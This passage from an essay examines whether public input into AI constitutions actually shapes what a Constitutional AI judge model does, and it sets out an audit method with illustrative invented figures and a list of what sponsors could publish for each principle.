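Defenders of public constitutions can argue that public agreement with the judge has value even if the public's wording doesn't influence it. Before the vote, nobody knew whether Americans wanted what the judge already preferred. Afterwards, a developer can claim their approval for at least some of the judge's defaults. But participants approved words such as "respectful", not the judge's interpretation of them. They saw no pairs of responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour. The argument also doesn't cover principles that contradict the judge's defaults.

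Another reply is that a published text is useful even if no model reads it, because people can hold the developer to it. Abiri (2024) gives the most developed version of this reply in *Public Constitutional AI*, arguing that a company's own constitution can't give an AI system democratic legitimacy, however good its principles are, because no political community made it. Abiri proposes that each country write one constitution for all the most powerful models used there. After public education and open consultation, a smaller group would draft the text in private, and the public would approve it by vote or through elected representatives. Huang and colleagues' process lacked this final approval step, and participants voted only on separate statements.

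Abiri would also create AI courts. A person who thought a system had violated the constitution could bring a case, and the rulings would become public precedents. Developers would train new models on both the constitution and these precedents, and independent auditors would check the results. The precedents could help when an AI judge is insensitive to wording, since a ruling on a particular output is much harder to misread than a principle about fairness. Each ruling against a system's usual behaviour would also supply something like a conflict pair.

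But Abiri explicitly assumes that Constitutional AI does what its developers claim, which is the point in dispute here. He also writes that sociological legitimacy depends on whether citizens believe the principles make decisions fairer, not on whether they do. That may well be how people come to accept authority, but it also means an ineffective constitution could do harm, since people might trust a system because of rules that had no effect on it. An Anthropic policy memo presents Collective Constitutional AI as a gain in transparency because developers can disclose in plain language the values that steer a model. If the judge ignores the text, publishing it doesn't disclose the values that steered the labels.

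The reply is still persuasive, because a user who reads that a chatbot should present all sides can complain when it doesn't, whatever caused the failure. The complaint is useful only if someone independent checks it and the developer has to respond. An AI auditor with the same defaults as the judge could miss the same failures, so people should do at least some of the checking.

The remaining reply is that the text may influence the model without the judge, through revised answers or training documents, as described earlier. If so, unchanged labels don't prove that the public had no influence, but the reply still needs evidence that the public's wording made the difference. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, a 2026 article by McMullan and Frazier in the legal publication Lawfare, calls AI constitutions the highest-leverage point in alignment. A developer can test whether a particular constitution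 has that much leverage.

### Public input since 2023

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that sought public views on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Spec itself. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

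The 80% does not show how much the Spec contributed, because OpenAI gave no figure for the same model without it. The company acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influences how it interprets the Spec. The ranker may have agreed with people largely because it had already learned what people like.

One part of the project came close to a principle-sensitivity test. A reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec, the ranker applied the amended text, and OpenAI selected the changes that improved agreement with participants. Apart from random variation, an edit could pass only if it altered some rankings, so this procedure would reject a good amendment that the ranker ignored. If participants wanted franker answers about sex and the ranker stayed cautious under every wording, agreement would not improve and the software would drop the proposal. A judge's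 defaults could therefore limit what the public can put in the text. Researchers also drafted some changes by hand, which gave amendments another route into the Spec.

After internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others. It did not promise participants the final decision, so in Coyne's terms it treated their rankings as evidence. This makes the project less vulnerable to the charge that public input is decorative than one that tells people they are writing the rules. However, OpenAI did not report comparing models trained on the old and new versions, so the effect of the changes on training is unknown.

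OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and describes its main readers as people, not models. The argument for publishing a standard is that it helps people tell whether an odd behaviour is a mistake or intended. OpenAI supports it with test scenarios that measure how well models comply with each section. Newer models comply better, but the scores don't measure the effect of the wording.

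Other proposals from 2026 concern policy rather than training. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast AI should develop. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI seeks a role for community assemblies in international AI governance. Neither aims to write a text for a judge to apply, so neither depends on whether a judge follows the wording.

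Public votes and rankings are imperfect measures too. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That figure comes from ratings of harm, and votes on general statements could be more or less stable. It is a reason to ask some participants about the same statement in different words, much as an audit paraphrases a principle for the judge. A judge should still follow a principle based on weakly held opinions, but the sponsor should find out whether the vote is reliable before adopting the principle.

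### Auditing one public principle

"Choose the response that is least scary" is a good principle to test because it probably conflicts with what a judge would choose by default on many pairs. If a user asks for a horror story, most judges will presumably prefer the more frightening one. The numbers below are invented to show how an audit would work.

The researchers collect 200 prompts, including requests for ghost stories and questions about symptoms and asteroid impacts. They write two responses to each prompt, as similar as possible except in how frightening they are. Several raters who do not know the judge's labels decide which response is scarier. The raters agree on 160 pairs, and the researchers set the other 40 aside. With no principle in the prompt, the judge picks the less scary response in 100 pairs and the scarier one in the remaining 60, which are the conflict pairs.

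| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rerun of an unchanged prompt | 5 of 160 labels change (3%) |
| Paraphrase of the principle | 8 of 160 labels change (5%) |
| Adding the principle, conflict pairs | 27 of 60 labels change as required (45%) |
| Adding the principle, agreement pairs | 3 of 100 labels change, all wrongly (3%) |
| Reversing the principle | 88 of 160 labels change as required (55%) |
| Adding all 75 principles, conflict pairs | 9 of 60 labels change to the less scary response (15%) |

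The public's wording clearly affects this judge, since ordinary inconsistency explains only a few of the 27 changes. The 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate is about 32% to 58%. The judge keeps its default on more than half of the pairs where the principle should have changed the label. The drop to 15% with all 75 principles may be due to a conflict between principles. Under another public principle, the judge should choose the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible", and a frightening story is more helpful to a user who wants horror. The constitution has no rule for resolving that conflict, so these labels don't show that the judge ignored the principle.

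The audit must also account for how often the principle comes up in training. Suppose the developer labels 150,000 pairs and software draws one of the 75 principles at random for each. "Least scary" is then used for about 2,000 pairs. If it is relevant to 2% of them, that leaves 40, of which about 15 would be conflict pairs at the rate found in the audit. A judge with 45% compliance would change about seven labels, and one with 100% compliance would change only 15 out of 150,000. The principle would then have almost no effect through the labels, mainly because of the choice of prompts rather than the judge. Choosing better prompts would fix this much more easily than improving the judge.

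The audit also cannot show whether the principle's wording matches what its supporters meant. They may have been thinking of a chatbot that threatens or unnerves its users, and might have been surprised to find that the principle ruled out ghost stories. A judge that keeps its default on ghost stories could be closer to their intention than one that follows the wording. The sponsor should show some of the pairs to the original participants and ask which response they meant the principle to favor. If they choose the ghost story, the principle needs rewriting, because leaving the judge to correct it silently would give the judge the authority that the process promised to the public.

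### What a sponsor should publish

Anthropic and CIP released the participants' anonymised votes, the code that selected the statements and both constitutions. This lets outsiders check how the public's opinions became a text, but not what the text then did. A sponsor could close that gap by publishing the following for each principle:

1. The statements it came from, and the support for them in each opinion group.
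2. The share of the training pairs to which it applies.
3. The conflict pairs used to test it, with the human readers' verdicts.
4. The compliance rate on those pairs, and the results of reversing and paraphrasing the principle.
5. The share of labels that change when an unedited prompt runs again on the same pairs.
6. Any difference in behaviour between models trained with and without the principle, if the sponsor has tested this.

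The sponsor should also name the judge, because a new judge would need a new audit. It should keep some conflict pairs private until training ends, so that nobody can train the judge on them.

A short summary could look like the following table, again with invented numbers. Each principle has 160 test pairs.

| Principle | Training pairs it applies to | Conflict pairs | Compliance | Labels changed on a rerun | Fair description |
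|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "least threatening or aggressive" | 30% | 4 | Too few pairs to tell | 1% | The judge already agrees |
| "least scary" | 2% | 60 | 45% | 3% | Partly followed but rarely relevant |
| "most likely to go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter" | 10% | 120 | 5% | 4% | No clear effect |

An overall flip rate would hide the differences between these principles. Participants who supported the first got what they wanted, whether or not their votes caused it. Those who supported the third did not, and they should be able to find that out. The developer may have good safety reasons for wanting its chatbot to have a filter, but it should then reject the principle openly, as OpenAI did with some proposed changes to its Spec, instead of adopting words that the judge won't apply.

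The sponsor should publish results for every principle, including those that failed. Even if none of the 75 had any effect, a test with a 5% false positive rate would make about four of them look effective, and the sponsor could report only those four.

Writing 160 pairs for each of 75 principles would take one person about 12 weeks, based on Gardner and colleagues' estimate for similar work. A sponsor with less money could begin with the principles that have no counterpart in the developer's own constitution, since these are most likely to require something the judge would not do anyway.
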